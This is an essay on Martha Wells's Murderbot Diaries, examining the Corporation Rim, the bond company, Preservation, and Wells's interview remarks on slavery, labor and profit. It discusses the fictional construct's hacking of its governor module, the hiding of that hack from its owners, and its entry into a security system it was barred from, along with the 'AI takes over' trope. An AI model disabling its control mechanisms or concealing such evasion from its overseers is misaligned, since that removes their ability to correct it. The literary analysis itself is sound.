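# Martha Wells on corporate power and the Corporation Rim in The Murderbot Diaries

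## The Corporation Rim and the bond company in the first four novellas, 2017 to 2018

The Murderbot Diaries is a science fiction series by the American writer Martha Wells. Its narrator, which calls itself Murderbot, is a security guard made of machine parts and cloned human tissue. A company built, owned and rented out the guard, which secretly freed itself. Wells, a native of Fort Worth, Texas, with a degree in anthropology, had written mostly fantasy since her debut in 1993, according to Locus' *Martha Wells* (2018). The first novella, *All Systems Red*, came out in May 2017, and three more followed in 2018: *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*. The series continued with the novel *Network Effect* (2020), the novella *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), the novel *System Collapse* (2023) and *Platform Decay* (2026), along with a few short stories. *All Systems Red* won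 the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novella, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, Martha* also lists a television adaptation, *Murderbot*, which began in 2025.

Most of the action takes place in the Corporation Rim, a region of space where corporations make the rules and own most of what people depend on. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Exit Strategy*, corporations there hold sovereign power and almost everything is for sale, including lives.

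Some of those lives are manufactured. A construct is a conscious being made of machine parts and cloned human tissue, which the Rim treats as property. Wells confirmed on a 2022 podcast, Embedded's *Robot Bechdel Test*, that constructs are not made by adding electronics to an existing human. Firms build them for particular jobs, so a SecUnit works as a security guard and a ComfortUnit provides sex. Wells has called their condition slavery. In The Verge's *Sci-fi author Martha Wells on writing a series about a robot*, from September 2017, she said she mixed flesh and machinery to make the line between robot and human so thin that readers would see it as arbitrary, and that the line was drawn for the convenience of people who hoped to make money from constructs.

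A construct's governor module, a device inside it, keeps it obedient by punishing disobedience with pain or death. The first chapter of *All Systems Red* shows how little counts as disobedience. After a creature bursts out of the ground and mauls a scientist, her colleague Ratthi offers to run back for the equipment, and Murderbot yells "No!" As a SecUnit, Murderbot must always speak respectfully to clients, even when a client's life is at risk, so HubSystem, the software that runs the team's habitat, could log the outburst and trigger a punishment. Murderbot is safe only because it hacked its module about four years (35,000 hours) earlier and has hidden this ever since. It expects that if anyone found out, the company would destroy its organic parts and cut up the rest for spares.

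Humans in the Rim can become corporate assets too. Indenture contracts bind workers to a corporation for years, and *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) points out that they sometimes extend across generations. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls indenture debt-slavery and places it among the harsh realities behind the books' light tone.

Wells did not plan this economy in advance. She wrote *All Systems Red* in 2016, in under a month, from an idea for a sad short story that ended with Murderbot's death. In the first scene she wrote, a scientist knocks on the door of the cubicle where the injured Murderbot is repairing itself and asks if it is all right. She developed the world around that scene later, and expanded it as her publisher asked for more books. In Life's Library's *All Systems Red* (2020), a podcast episode with the writer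 Hank Green, she said that everything she was mad about in 2016 went into the stories. She told Liptak, in *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot* (2021), that she was also depressed and did not want to be in the world she was in, which is partly where Murderbot's appetite for television comes from. She did not name an event or a company as the cause in either interview.

When the first book appeared, Semel asked Wells in *Exclusive Interview* (2017) whether she had set out to write something political. Wells said she had set out to write a story, that she thinks all fiction is political, and that this story takes place in a society "where profits are more important than people". She also thought corporate control on this scale needed modern technology, which is one reason the book is not a fantasy.

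### The bond in *All Systems Red*

Murderbot's owner is a bond company, which insures expeditions and contracts and requires clients to rent its equipment and guards. Wells described it to Semel as "basically an insurance company". The plot of *All Systems Red* depends on how such a firm makes and loses money.

The clients are PreservationAux, eight scientists from Preservation, an independent society outside the Rim. They hold an option on a planet's resources and want to survey it before deciding whether to bid for a share. According to Wells's page for *The Murderbot Diaries*, the company must approve and supply planetary missions, so the team has to buy a bond, which comes with a rental contract. The habitat, aircraft, medical system and Murderbot all belong to the company. Dr. Mensah, who leads the team, logged about ten protests to try to avoid taking a SecUnit, but she had to take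 one.

The bond company has little reason to supply good equipment, because its customers have to rent from it. Contracts in this society go to the lowest bidder, and the equipment is poor. Murderbot complains that its makers gave it decent education modules only on murdering, and that even those are the cheap versions. After the creature's attack, the automated MedSystem concentrates on the scientist who is bleeding and fails to notice that the other one is in shock. Murderbot has to talk him out of the crater, and it later remarks that mistakes like this are the reason clients need constructs. Wells once worked as a programmer, and she told Liptak that she drew on the experience, including software updates that destroy everything because nobody had quite finished them. The shoddy equipment also delays the scientists' discovery that somebody has sabotaged them. When they find that their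 hazard report contains no warning about the creature and that their maps have gaps, ordinary company incompetence is a plausible explanation.

The company earns a second income from the same contract. The SecUnits it rents to clients record what those clients say and do, and the company searches the recordings for anything it can sell. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot says matter-of-factly that the company does not tell clients about this, but everyone knows and nobody can stop it. Wells told Liptak that the company had distorted the meaning of security until a guard was more like a prison guard. The data mining is a large part of what she means, since a SecUnit watches the people it protects at least as closely as it watches for danger.

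Green compared the arrangement to social media, where companies treat everything a user does as a chance to make money. Wells agreed, and added that people often have no choice if they want to communicate with each other. Green was also struck that nobody in the book treats this world as a dystopia. "It's amazing how quickly we accept it," Wells replied. But Green was wrong to compare the company to something like a monopoly. The company in the novella has competitors, and competition affects what it will and will not do.

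About halfway through *All Systems Red*, the scientists learn that DeltFall, another survey team on the planet, is dead, and begin to suspect that the company is behind it. Murderbot doubts it, for commercial reasons. The bond requires the company to keep its clients safe or pay compensation for death and injury, and it owes the money to the heirs even if the deaths were not its fault. DeltFall was a large operation, so the payout will be enormous, and the company hates spending money. Dead clients are also bad for business, since customers have plenty of other bond companies to choose from.

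The argument is good as far as it goes, but it includes nothing about anyone at the company caring whether the scientists live. The company protects them as an insurer protects a building. This protection is real, and a frightened client might reasonably prefer it to good intentions, but it extends only as far as the company's liability. It does not cover Murderbot, which loses a fifth of its body mass in the first chapter and goes back to a storage room to repair itself among weapons and drones. Nor does it lead clients to value one another. Murderbot recalls other contracts on which the people in charge would have told it to put down the bleeding human and fetch the equipment. Wells later told Liptak that the corporation that designed Murderbot "just didn't care" so long as it did what it was supposed to do.

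In the same conversation, Murderbot says that the company would happily take a bribe to conceal other survey teams on the planet if it thought it could get away with it. Because of the payout, the company would not help one client murder two others. This implies, although Murderbot does not say so, that the company would help if the bribe were large enough.

Murderbot says the company is "like an evil vending machine" because it does what a customer wants for money, until somebody else puts in more and tells it to stop. David Dark quotes the line in *Let My Machine Talk to Me*, a 2023 essay in Paste. He does not say which book it comes from, but it closely fits the reasoning in *All Systems Red*. A vending machine has neither malice nor loyalty towards its customers. Dark reads the company as a morally unaccountable entity made of money, and the data mining as a portrait of the present, in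 which abusive people strip-mine everyone's lives for their own ends. This is stronger than anything Wells was saying in 2017, and it places the blame slightly differently. "Abusive people" suggests villains, but the novellas have hardly any, and the company does most of its harm through ordinary cost control.

### GrayCris and the mine

A third survey team, from another corporation called GrayCris, is behind the killings in *All Systems Red*. It has found the remains of an alien civilization on the planet and wants to exploit them, which the law restricts. The other two teams might notice, so GrayCris kills one and tries to kill the other. Its agents get at the DeltFall team partly through the team's rented guards. When Murderbot visits the DeltFall habitat, hacked SecUnits attack it and force malware on it to turn it into a "gun puppet", a phrase quoted in Reactor's *The Martha Wells Book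 Club* (2025). Because the bond requires each team to house an armed SecUnit, anyone who takes control of the SecUnit can control the team.

That scene sets up the second book. Murderbot has left Mensah, who bought it from the company, and wants to know about an earlier contract on which it killed a number of humans. In *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), it returns to the mining facility where this happened. It remembers the killings only vaguely, because the company wiped its memory, incompletely, and put it back to work. Wells told The Verge that the killings caused Murderbot to hack its governor module, so it was still a company product under company control during the massacre. Summaries of the series sometimes put the hack first.

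At the mine, Murderbot learns that a rival mining operation had sent in malware as sabotage. The malware infected the SecUnits, which killed the miners, and the facility's unarmed ComfortUnits died trying to stop the SecUnits. The crime Murderbot named itself for turns out to be closer to an industrial accident that began with a competitor looking for an advantage. Along the way, Murderbot also guards three young researchers whose former employer has kept their work and tries to kill them when they come back for it. The researchers have to hire their own guard, and the one they find is a runaway SecUnit passing as human, which shows how little help a worker in the Rim can expect.

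At the start of *Rogue Protocol*, Murderbot shares a transport with a group of workers on their way to an indenture. SuperSummary's *Rogue Protocol* explains that they will work for 20 years before they are paid. Their employer will house them but deduct the cost of food, energy and medical care from their earnings. Murderbot notes that the company at least never charged it for its own repairs, but also that nobody asked whether it wanted to be a SecUnit. The workers did sign up, and Wells leaves the reader to judge how much of a choice that was.

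The book then returns to GrayCris, as Murderbot searches for evidence against the corporation at a facility it has abandoned. GrayCris had used terraforming as a cover for digging up alien remains, and it meant to let the facility fall out of the sky and burn, destroying the proof. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot frees Mensah, whom GrayCris is holding prisoner, and hands over what it has found. According to the publisher's description of *Exit Strategy* on Apple Books, the evidence could stop GrayCris from "destroying more colonists in its never-ending quest for profit".

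GrayCris and the bond company both weigh people's lives against money. GrayCris kills people who stand between it and a profit, while the bond company prefers to keep its clients alive because their deaths are an expense. The scientists of PreservationAux survive the first book partly because keeping them alive happens to save the bond company money.

The GrayCris plot also complicates the description of the Rim as a place where corporations are sovereign and can do almost anything. GrayCris hides its activities by inventing a terraforming project and destroying evidence, and it takes a hostage when it risks exposure. A corporation with no law or rival to fear would not bother. The Rim evidently has some rules, at least about alien remains, and other companies powerful enough to punish a culprit. SuperSummary must therefore be mistaken in saying that GrayCris runs nearly every aspect of life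 there. GrayCris is one corporation among many, and by the fourth book it is in serious trouble.

### What Murderbot leaves out

The novellas explain very little about how the Rim works, so it is not surprising that readers' guides get such things wrong. Wells told Green that the company has a name, as the other corporations do, but that Murderbot never uses it. MPR News' *Sulky, cynical 'Murderbot' is one of sci-fi's most human characters* (2019) mistakenly told readers that the firm is called "The Company." Wells said the name was one of many details so intrinsic to how Murderbot sees the world that she had struggled to find a place in the text to discuss them, and that she had finally touched on it in *Network Effect*. Nothing in the first four books shows that the omission was deliberate. Readers who know that it was can easily hear some hostility in it, though Wells did not put it that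 way. It also suits a character that one firm has owned for its whole life, and for whom no other company has mattered.

Murderbot's vocabulary is slanted in other ways. It always distinguishes humans from augmented humans, who have implants in their brains or bodies. Wells told Green that the humans don't think of this as a difference. Murderbot does, because an augmented human was more likely to notice that it had hacked its governor module. The distinction therefore reflects Murderbot's fears, though Green at first took it for a social fact about the Rim.

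A larger gap comes from how little Murderbot has seen. Wells said readers hear hardly anything about life on planets because Murderbot really knows only mining camps and the station terminals it passed through on the way to its contracts. It picked up everything else from serials, which she told Liptak are not always accurate. She wanted readers to learn about the world as slowly as Murderbot does. This makes it harder to treat the Rim as a model of an economy. The novellas don't show a boardroom, and they give little sense of how an ordinary employee with a decent job might live, or whether many such people exist. A narrator who had worked in an office might have described a more comfortable Rim, but would probably never have looked inside the cubicle where the company kept its guard.

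## Preservation and Dr. Mensah, the society outside corporate rule

In *All Systems Red*, Preservation is little more than the place Murderbot's clients come from. Wells added detail over the next few years, mainly in *Exit Strategy* (2018), *Network Effect* (2020), a short story and *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), which is set before *Network Effect*. Readers can learn a good deal from these works about how people live on Preservation, but little about how it supports itself financially.

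### The people a company left behind

Preservation's founders were colonists whose parent company gave up on their world and left them there. A ship under Captain Consuela Makeba found and rescued them. In a passage of *Exit Strategy* quoted on the fan-run Murderbot Wiki, Mensah explains that the trip took almost two hundred years, which the refugees spent in suspension boxes. This is why people on Preservation can still speak of the rescue as something that happened to their grandparents. The refugees turned the ship into a space station and allied with two nearby systems that people like them had settled earlier. When ships from the Corporation Rim found them, they refused the Rim's help. Mensah says the refusal kept them independent but doesn't explain why, though presumably a corporation's help would have come with a contract.

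Preservation elects a planetary leader, who serves a term and works with a council. The law also requires elected officials to keep their normal jobs while in office, according to the Murderbot Wiki. This explains why a head of government leads a small survey team on a dangerous planet in the first book.

Everyone on Preservation gets free food, shelter, education and medical care, whatever job they do, and nobody has to sign up for contract labor. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot contrasts this with the Rim, where such contracts can take up 80 to 90 percent of a person's life. Residents of the planet trade with each other through a complicated barter system, with a currency for visitors and for dealings with outsiders. Crime is mostly drunken damage and breaches of the cargo rules. MPR News' *Murderbot meets Miss Marple in 'Fugitive Telemetry'* (2021) notes that when someone is murdered on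 the station, the scanner the investigators need is at a local school for Preventative Health Check Day.

Wells's short story *Home* (2021) has the best small contrasts between Preservation and the Corporation Rim. A hotel pantry on the station is free to anyone who walks in, and people who use the public showers are asked only to put their towels in the cleaning unit. Nobody has advertisements forced into their feed, the data stream that people receive through implants or worn devices. The bond company rented out guards that recorded everything, but many places on Preservation have no cameras, and Murderbot has to ask for drones to see into them. After Mensah's kidnapping, the company offered her trauma support, and Murderbot wonders why she refused it. When it asks, "Is it free here?", her colleague Arada is just as puzzled that anyone would charge for it.

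### Why Murderbot leaves

At the end of *All Systems Red*, Mensah buys Murderbot and offers it a home on Preservation and an education in anything it likes, but Murderbot secretly leaves on a cargo ship.

Readers often ask Wells why Murderbot didn't go with Mensah. She told Life's Library in 2020 that staying would have been like "trading up to better captors". Mensah's people meant well in wanting to take care of Murderbot, but it no longer wanted humans to take care of it or make its decisions. It wanted an equal footing, though Wells doubted that it had put any of this into words for itself. She made the same point to Wendell that year in *All About Murderbot with Martha Wells*, using the phrase "a nicer captor". She added that Mensah began with a bit of a savior complex but soon grew out of it, and that everyone would have seen Murderbot as a dependent if it had stayed.

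Wells also gave Life's Library a plainer reason. Even after hacking its governor module, Murderbot had stayed on company contracts because it feared the unknown, a fear Wells based partly on the agoraphobia she had growing up. Leaving first seemed possible after it lost its armor, walked through a station and found that nobody was looking at it.

"Captors" is a harsh word for people who had just saved Murderbot's life, but Preservation does require a construct to have a human guardian. Murderbot comments in *All Systems Red* that "guardian is a nicer word than owner" (quoted in Menendez, 2022, *Rebel Cyborgs*). The roles also differ in practice, since the company treated Murderbot as equipment, while Mensah wanted to send it to school. A guardian is not an owner in any ordinary sense, but children outgrow their guardians, and K. Eason's essay *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines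 of Corporate Capitalism* mentions no point at which a construct stops needing one. Eason suspects that the rule is there for the comfort of humans as much as constructs, and calls the resulting personhood "separate and not quite equal".

Mensah owned Murderbot once she bought it, however briefly she meant to use that ownership. Her kindness affected what she would do with her power over Murderbot, but it did not remove the power. If she had changed her mind or died, Murderbot would have had to hope that the next person was as decent. The guardianship is a milder case of the same problem. Wells's remark seems right about both, as long as the word "better" stays in it.

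Eason finds a better model in ART, a research ship with a mind of its own that belongs to a university outside corporate control. ART offers Murderbot help and several possible futures without conditions. This is true of *Artificial Condition*, but in *Network Effect* the same ship, captured and desperate, sends armed raiders to seize Murderbot and puts Mensah's daughter in danger. Preservation's people are more careful about consent. In *Exit Strategy*, when they ask Murderbot a second time to come home with them, their colleague Pin-Lee gives it money and fake identity cards so that it can leave whenever it wants and will know it is not "some kind of prisoner or pet".

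The law had not changed between the two invitations. Murderbot had proved that it could look after itself, and a few humans had given it the means to leave them. Its freedom on Preservation at this stage depends more on those people than on any institution.

### Mensah's argument with her own side

*Home* takes place just after *Exit Strategy* and follows Mensah instead of Murderbot. She has returned from captivity to find the Planetary Council uneasy about Murderbot, whom she brought with her as a guest. Ephraim, a friend and the previous planetary leader, asks whether this is really a good idea. She answers that if she had known what would happen, she would have picked another planet to survey. This is a lie because, with a different planet and a different bond company, SecUnit (her name for Murderbot, which has never given her permission to use its private one) would still be somebody's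 property, working contracts until a client's greed or indifference got it killed.

She can't make the others see this. Most people on Preservation have no real experience of the Rim and know it mainly as a source of cartoonish villains in serials. Murderbot's idea of Preservation also comes largely from serials.

Ephraim does not dispute that SecUnit is a person or that it qualifies as a refugee, because everyone on Preservation descends from refugees whose rescue somebody judged not cost-effective. He worries that Mensah has brought a product of "corporate surveillance capitalism" to the seat of government, and he asks whether she can separate the person from the purpose it was made for. "The person separated itself," she says. Murderbot did free itself, and it has since risked its life for her, but her answer doesn't fully address his concern about what a heavily armed stranger might do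 next. Throughout the conversation, Murderbot sends Mensah requests for weapons, ending with a gunship, on forms from a security system it is not supposed to be able to enter. Mensah knows it is joking, but Ephraim could reasonably take the requests seriously.

Mensah admits that she shared the prejudice. On the survey, she and her colleagues had come to see their SecUnit as a faceless machine, until they heard it talk a terrified man out of a crater. Bharadwaj, a scientist who was mauled by a creature that day, says the Rim's propaganda "worked on us". She is planning a documentary series about constructs. Bots on Preservation have some legal protection but lack full autonomy, and the existing rules don't cover constructs, which are neither bots nor humans. Bharadwaj thinks she can win constructs more protection on Preservation, but complains that this feels like very little. Mensah expects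 even the best outcome to take years.

Unlike her fellow councilors, Mensah was held for ransom by GrayCris. For a few days she was a thing with a price, and she scolds herself for comparing this to what SecUnit went through. She decides she can give it only time and a fairly safe place to make its own decisions. She then asks whether it really wants anything on those forms, and it says it wants small drones and asks if they are a bribe.

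### The wrong machine

In *Fugitive Telemetry*, the argument moves from the council to the police. Senior Officer Indah, who runs Station Security, doesn't trust Murderbot and has made it agree not to hack the station's private systems. When a traveler is found dead, Mensah asks Murderbot to help investigate, and Indah's officers have to put up with it. *Liz Bourke and Adrienne Martini Review Fugitive Telemetry by Martha Wells* (2021) describes Murderbot's new home as a society that is "at best, uncomfortable with it". Murderbot considers using a human name on its public ID, so that people needn't think about what it is, but settles on "SecUnit". Menendez reads this choice as forcing people to deal with Murderbot as neither a bot nor a human.

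The dead man was part of an escape route for people fleeing forced labor at BreharWallHan, a mining operation. The latest group is hiding in a storage module with a day's worth of air. Bounty hunters have seized the module and are about to throw it into space with the people inside. Murderbot reaches them in an inflatable rescue dinghy. The refugees are wary and at first send out only a few parents and children, but Station Security eventually brings in the rest. Preservation helps these people, whom the mine's owners consider runaways, roughly as Makeba helped Preservation's founders.

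The murderer is Balin, a bot that had been working in the port. Under its casing is a combat machine that BreharWallHan's owners control. The council was right to fear that a corporation might get a dangerous product onto the station, but it was watching Murderbot instead of Balin. People had been suspicious of Murderbot, which told them what it was, but accepted a port worker that looked familiar. In the final fight, a crowd of the station's ordinary bots comes to support Murderbot, and Balin shuts itself down. Indah offers to pay Murderbot for its work and to hire it again. It accepts, on the condition that the cases are really weird. Paid work from Indah, who still has doubts about Murderbot, is arguably closer to the equal footing Wells had in mind than anything Mensah's affection could provide.

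### Wells on utopia, and the missing economics

In a 2025 Scientific American interview, *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, the interviewer called the Rim a dystopia and Preservation a kind of utopia, but Wells disliked both words. She said that if the Rim is a dystopia, so is our own world, and that the term almost makes light of reality because it sounds hopeless and excuses people from trying to fix anything. A utopia is perfect by definition, so nobody has to think about its problems either. She pointed out that some people in the Rim live "mostly okay", which the early novellas hardly show. For her, the difference between the two places is that people on Preservation still have prejudices but are "actually working on them".

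She was less strict in 2020, when she agreed with Green that Murderbot's world was very dystopian. Her later objection is also a little unfair to dystopias, since plenty of people write them as warnings, hoping that somebody will act. The claim about Preservation is more convincing. A small movement to give constructs and advanced bots full citizenship existed there before Murderbot arrived. Bharadwaj has her documentary, and even Indah partly changes her mind. Progress is slow, and the guardianship rule is a serious fault in a society that prides itself on leaving nobody behind. But a construct's friends on Preservation can at least try to change the law. In the Rim, the constructs and workers Murderbot meets who get free do so by running away, by hacking or because somebody buys them.

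Menendez calls Preservation Station a "socialist almost-utopia". The "almost" partly meets Wells's objection, but Menendez drops the word later in the same essay. The best reason to keep it is her own view that Murderbot left because Preservation would not have given it full autonomy.

The label "socialist" is harder to judge. The economist David Friedman also uses it in *Books I Like*, where he says he enjoys the novels but dislikes their politics. He describes a society that gives away food and housing, "mechanism for doing it unclear". In his view, people get strangers to help them through love, trade or force, love isn't enough for complicated projects among thousands of people, and societies that tried to do without markets have a bad record unless they were very small. This description goes too far, because Preservation uses barter, which is a form of trade, and also has a currency.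 Friedman also suspects that stories without scarcity appeal to readers because good people in them never have to fight each other. Mensah and Ephraim are both good people, and they spend most of a scene fighting, although not over anything scarce.

His question about the mechanism is fair, and the books don't answer it. Murderbot calls the arrangement "some strange system" and traces it to the original crew's promise to take care of everyone forever if they would board the ship. That promise explains why people on Preservation feel bound to feed each other, but not who grows the food, who does the unpleasant jobs, or what happens to somebody who would rather not work. Preservation also needs the Rim's money for its surveys and bids, and when GrayCris demanded a ransom for Mensah, her colleagues could not raise enough. It also isn't clear how much of the work bots do. If bots without full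 autonomy do a large share of it, some of Preservation's generosity depends on workers who aren't entirely free.

Wells still likes the place. "Would be nice to live in Preservation," she told Wendell when they talked again in 2026. Wendell admired how its spaces let people meet their needs without discomfort, and Wells agreed that there is always somewhere to sit down and something to look at. She had not wanted everyone there to be a "space hippie", as Wendell put it. She admitted there is a lot of that, but said others moved there from elsewhere or are just different. She named Indah, who has to deal with the outside world coming in, and Gurathin, from Mensah's survey team.

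Wells has one more Murderbot book under contract, which will be the last for a while. She has long wanted to write a big story about Preservation, set on the planet or elsewhere in its system. In *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What’s Next for Murderbot* (Byrd, 2026), she says such plans tend to shrink once she starts writing, but she hopes to manage it this time, "if I can come up with a good idea".

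## Wells on slavery, labor and the profit motive, 2020 to 2024

Some readers have mistaken *All Systems Red* for robot horror, and others for a cute robot story. The cover shows Murderbot in full armor, and Wells told Life's Library in 2020 that some places listed the book as robot horror when it came out. She thought "human horror" was closer, since the robots in it are horrified by the humans. She also told Embedded about a stranger on Twitter who was angry with a fan for recommending the book because, the stranger said, Murderbot kills all the humans, which it doesn't. Wells has said much more about the readers who took it for a cute robot story.

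Wells said much of this in April 2024, in the annual Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University (2024). She spoke to 95 people, according to Locus' *2024 Williamson Lectureship* (2024), and later posted the text on her website. She found it very weird that people read Murderbot as a cute robot, because she thought she "was writing a story about slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy". Freethought Blogs' *You’ve all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024) quotes the passage in which she added that people have always been good at ignoring things they don't want to pay attention to.

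In her 2020 conversation with Hank Green for Life's Library, Wells said that some readers talk about Murderbot "coming to consciousness", as if it had been an ordinary machine until it hacked its governor module. In fact, all SecUnits and ComfortUnits are conscious, and the modules completely control them. If Murderbot were an exception, it would be the Rim's only victim among these units. In Wells's version, hacking the module changed what Murderbot could do, but not its capacity to suffer. The SecUnits that attack it at the DeltFall habitat are conscious captives too.

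Wells was also surprised by how strongly some readers resisted the word slavery, as was Green, since characters in the book use it. He suggested that Murderbot's tone might be the reason. Murderbot is sarcastic about its situation and plainly dislikes it, but it talks about the company much as people talk about a hailstorm, as something bad but not immoral. Wells agreed only in part. She thinks Murderbot knows its treatment is wrong, but it has never known anything else and would not expect a company to have morals. She had tried to make it face its feelings more directly in the later books.

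Green's explanation gives readers of the first novella some excuse, but it works less well for *Artificial Condition*, in which one of the main characters is an enslaved ComfortUnit. In the lecture, Wells recalled that a reviewer for a major publication had wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. Grossberg (2025), in *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy*, quotes Wells's comment that Murderbot does call the ComfortUnit a sexbot, "but I don't know, maybe that was too subtle".

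At the same event, Wells said that bodily autonomy and ownership had always interested her, as a reaction to trauma, and that she had suffered a lot of emotional and mental abuse when she was younger. She also called the setting a "corporate dystopia", a term she would object to a year later. Locus reports both remarks, and the first is a reason not to read the series as a treatise on economics. Wells used a company as a convincing modern owner in order to write about what it is like for somebody else to control your body.

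### Why the company made its guards intelligent

Green asked whether the company had deliberately given SecUnits social anxiety to make them better at their job. Wells didn't think so. She attributed the anxiety to the pressure of the governor module and the situation SecUnits are in. In her account, the company made its guards more intelligent because more autonomous guards make more money. But intelligent guards understand their own position, which leads to anxiety and depression. "You're smart enough to know what's going on," she said. The company thought only about profit, not about what this would do to the individuals.

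Wells gave this account herself, but she was speaking off the cuff, trying to remember a line in which Dr. Mensah calls the extra intelligence a horrible compromise. The first four novellas never show the company making the decision, but their events agree with her account. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot talks a terrified scientist out of a crater, which takes judgment, and clients are paying for that judgment. Menendez adds, from *Artificial Condition*, that constructs contain human brain tissue apparently because it makes their minds more flexible and because it was cheaper. The resulting misery costs the company nothing as long as the guard keeps working, so the company has no commercial reason to prevent it.

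A commenter on the Freethought Blogs post, chrislawson, objected to stories of this kind because he could not see why anyone, except out of sadism, would build a machine for a task and then give it the agency to resent that task. In Wells's account, the company had another motive. It wanted a guard with judgment, and resentment came as a side effect.

A designer might hope to build a clever guard that enjoyed guarding, and the company may have partly succeeded. Green pointed out that Murderbot goes on protecting people after it hacks its module, and asked whether this wish was its own or part of its programming. Wells said she never settles the question in the text, and added that human brains also have programming, which makes people want food and sleep. Even if the company did install the wish to protect people, and so gave Murderbot work that suited it, Murderbot was still miserable because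 it objected to being owned. To prevent that, the company would also have had to make it like having an owner.

Earlier in the conversation, Green had compared SecUnits to soldiers. He said societies think of soldiers as both a little more and a little less than people, which makes it easier to send them into danger. Wells thought the comparison also applied to farm workers, fast food workers and anybody else in the service industry. She said the people who need those services "don't want to give anybody who does them an internal life".

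Here the blame shifts from owners to customers. The profit motive explains why SecUnits suffer, but the people who fail to notice are often the clients, at first even the kindly scientists of PreservationAux. Wells was comparing this inattention to how people treat fast-food workers. She did not claim that those workers are slaves, which would have made her point much weaker. Readers make a similar mistake if they enjoy Murderbot's jokes without registering that a company owns it.

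### The rampage

Humans in the Rim assume that a SecUnit without a working governor module will immediately start killing people. Wells explained this belief in an essay for New Scientist, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, which shares several sentences with the lecture. She wrote that it "has more to do with guilt than any other factor". In her view, the enslavers know on some level that it is wrong to treat sentient beings as disposable tools, and they expect the constructs to want vengeance because they would want it themselves.

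This is hard to reconcile with her earlier description of the company. In 2021 she said that Murderbot's makers "just didn't care", and a firm that never thinks about its guards' feelings can hardly feel guilty about them. Guilt is more plausible in people who deal with SecUnits in person, such as clients and mine supervisors. But even they have a simpler reason to be afraid, since SecUnits are strong and heavily armed, and few people in the Rim would know that malware caused the killings at the mine.

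Menendez's explanation is more commercial. She argues that corporations make shows about murderous rogue SecUnits while also building real SecUnits to kill on command, and that the resulting fear makes it very hard for escaped constructs to live among humans. At the mine, the belief that SecUnits are murderous also helped conceal one corporation's sabotage of another. Menendez does not show that anybody planned the shows for this purpose, and rogue SecUnits may simply make popular villains. But she is right about the shows' effect, which extends to Murderbot. It dislikes shows with SecUnits in them, and it goes back to the mine partly because it fears the shows are accurate.

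Wells finds the same argument at the origin of robot fiction. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* brought the word robot into English from a Czech word for forced labor. In the play, a corporation makes artificial beings to serve humans, and they revolt. Čapek opposed the enslavement of sentient beings and was "pretty clear on that point", Wells said in a part of the lecture reproduced in Liptak's *Machine revolt*. She therefore finds it interesting that so many later authors assume humans may create a sentient being whose only purpose is to serve them. In many of their stories, the machine objects and goes on a murderous rampage, and brave humans have to defeat it. In the essay, Wells adds that the rampage then becomes the justification for enslaving and destroying the machine. This reasoning is circular, because the machine turned violent only after it was enslaved.

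The robots in *R.U.R.* also kill every human but one, so Wells must be objecting to how later authors assign the blame for such violence. The play also anticipates her account of the bond company. One of its scientists is working on giving the robots a sense of pain so that they will stop damaging themselves, and he says his reasons are industrial.

In the lecture, Wells quoted the novelist Ann Leckie, who sees the "AI takes over" plot as a slave revolt in which the slaves are the villains. Leckie thinks such stories influence how people react to real oppressed groups, by reinforcing the idea that those who seek justice threaten everyone's existence. The passage that Freethought Blogs quotes contains no evidence that fiction has this effect, and slaveholders feared revolts long before anyone wrote about robots, so the stories may only repeat an old fear. The blogger goes further than either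 novelist and says that the people behind today's AI want slaves.

Wells wrote of many stories, not all, and one of the well-known exceptions is Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, which K. Eason compares with Wells's books in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism*. The film is sympathetic to its replicants, artificial people whom the Tyrell Corporation makes for military, industrial and sexual slavery. At the start, an examiner tests a replicant called Leon for empathy by describing a tortoise lying on its back in the sun while Leon does nothing to help. The examiner shows no feeling, while Leon becomes more and more upset and finally shoots him. A commenter under the essay pointed out that Philip K. Dick argues the reverse in the original novel, where the androids really do lack empathy. Scott shifted the audience's sympathy to the replicants but kept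 the violence, and Eason says that they have no real choice except a doomed rebellion.

With its module hacked, Murderbot could go on the killing spree that everyone expects, but it decides to "half-ass its job and watch entertainment media instead", as Wells put it in the lecture. She added that humans often make the same choice, which is probably one reason the species still exists. The idea of a machine that declines to kill was not new. One influence she named was the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer plays through one nuclear war after another and concludes that nobody can win. She thought of it again during a documentary about the *Lord of the Rings* films, when she learned that the battle software had kept making its digital soldiers run away. She said the program was no more sentient than a coffee mug, though it was tempting to imagine that it had decided fighting was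 wrong.

In the New Scientist essay, Wells describes television as a large part of what later makes a real escape possible for Murderbot. Its first free act is to search the feed without human oversight. The serials it finds there give it some context for human behavior and its own emotions, and teach it how to get around in a world it has never been part of.

Wells left out the rampage that other authors had used to justify slavery, which may help to explain why some readers saw Murderbot as a cute robot and failed to notice that it was a slave. Murderbot would rather watch television than kill its owners, so readers find it pleasant company and have no reason to feel threatened by it.

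### Constructs and workers

Before the series begins, Murderbot has learned about people mostly at mining colonies, where the company rented it out to supervise indentured workers. In the essay, Wells says Murderbot saw humans there only at their worst, "angry, terrified, resentful, trapped and hurting each other". They also hurt the constructs when they had the chance. The corporations that run the colonies regard their employees as "only slightly less discardable than the constructs and bots".

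A SecUnit at a mine is therefore a slave who works as a jailer. A miner has good reason to hate the guard that stops him from leaving, and the guard will suffer or die if it lets him go. The owners probably benefit from this, since the miners direct their anger at the nearest armed guard while the people who profit are somewhere else. The SecUnit's role as a jailer also makes the comparison with low-paid workers more awkward than it was in 2020. A farm worker might recognize something of Murderbot's position, but Murderbot's job on the farm would be to stop the workers from leaving.

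Constructs resemble badly treated employees in some ways. The company rents Murderbot to clients for a fee, much as a labor agency supplies temporary staff, but it doesn't have to pay Murderbot. Clients use a SecUnit for one contract and never have to think about it again. Like many workers, a SecUnit does a job that people notice mainly when something goes wrong.

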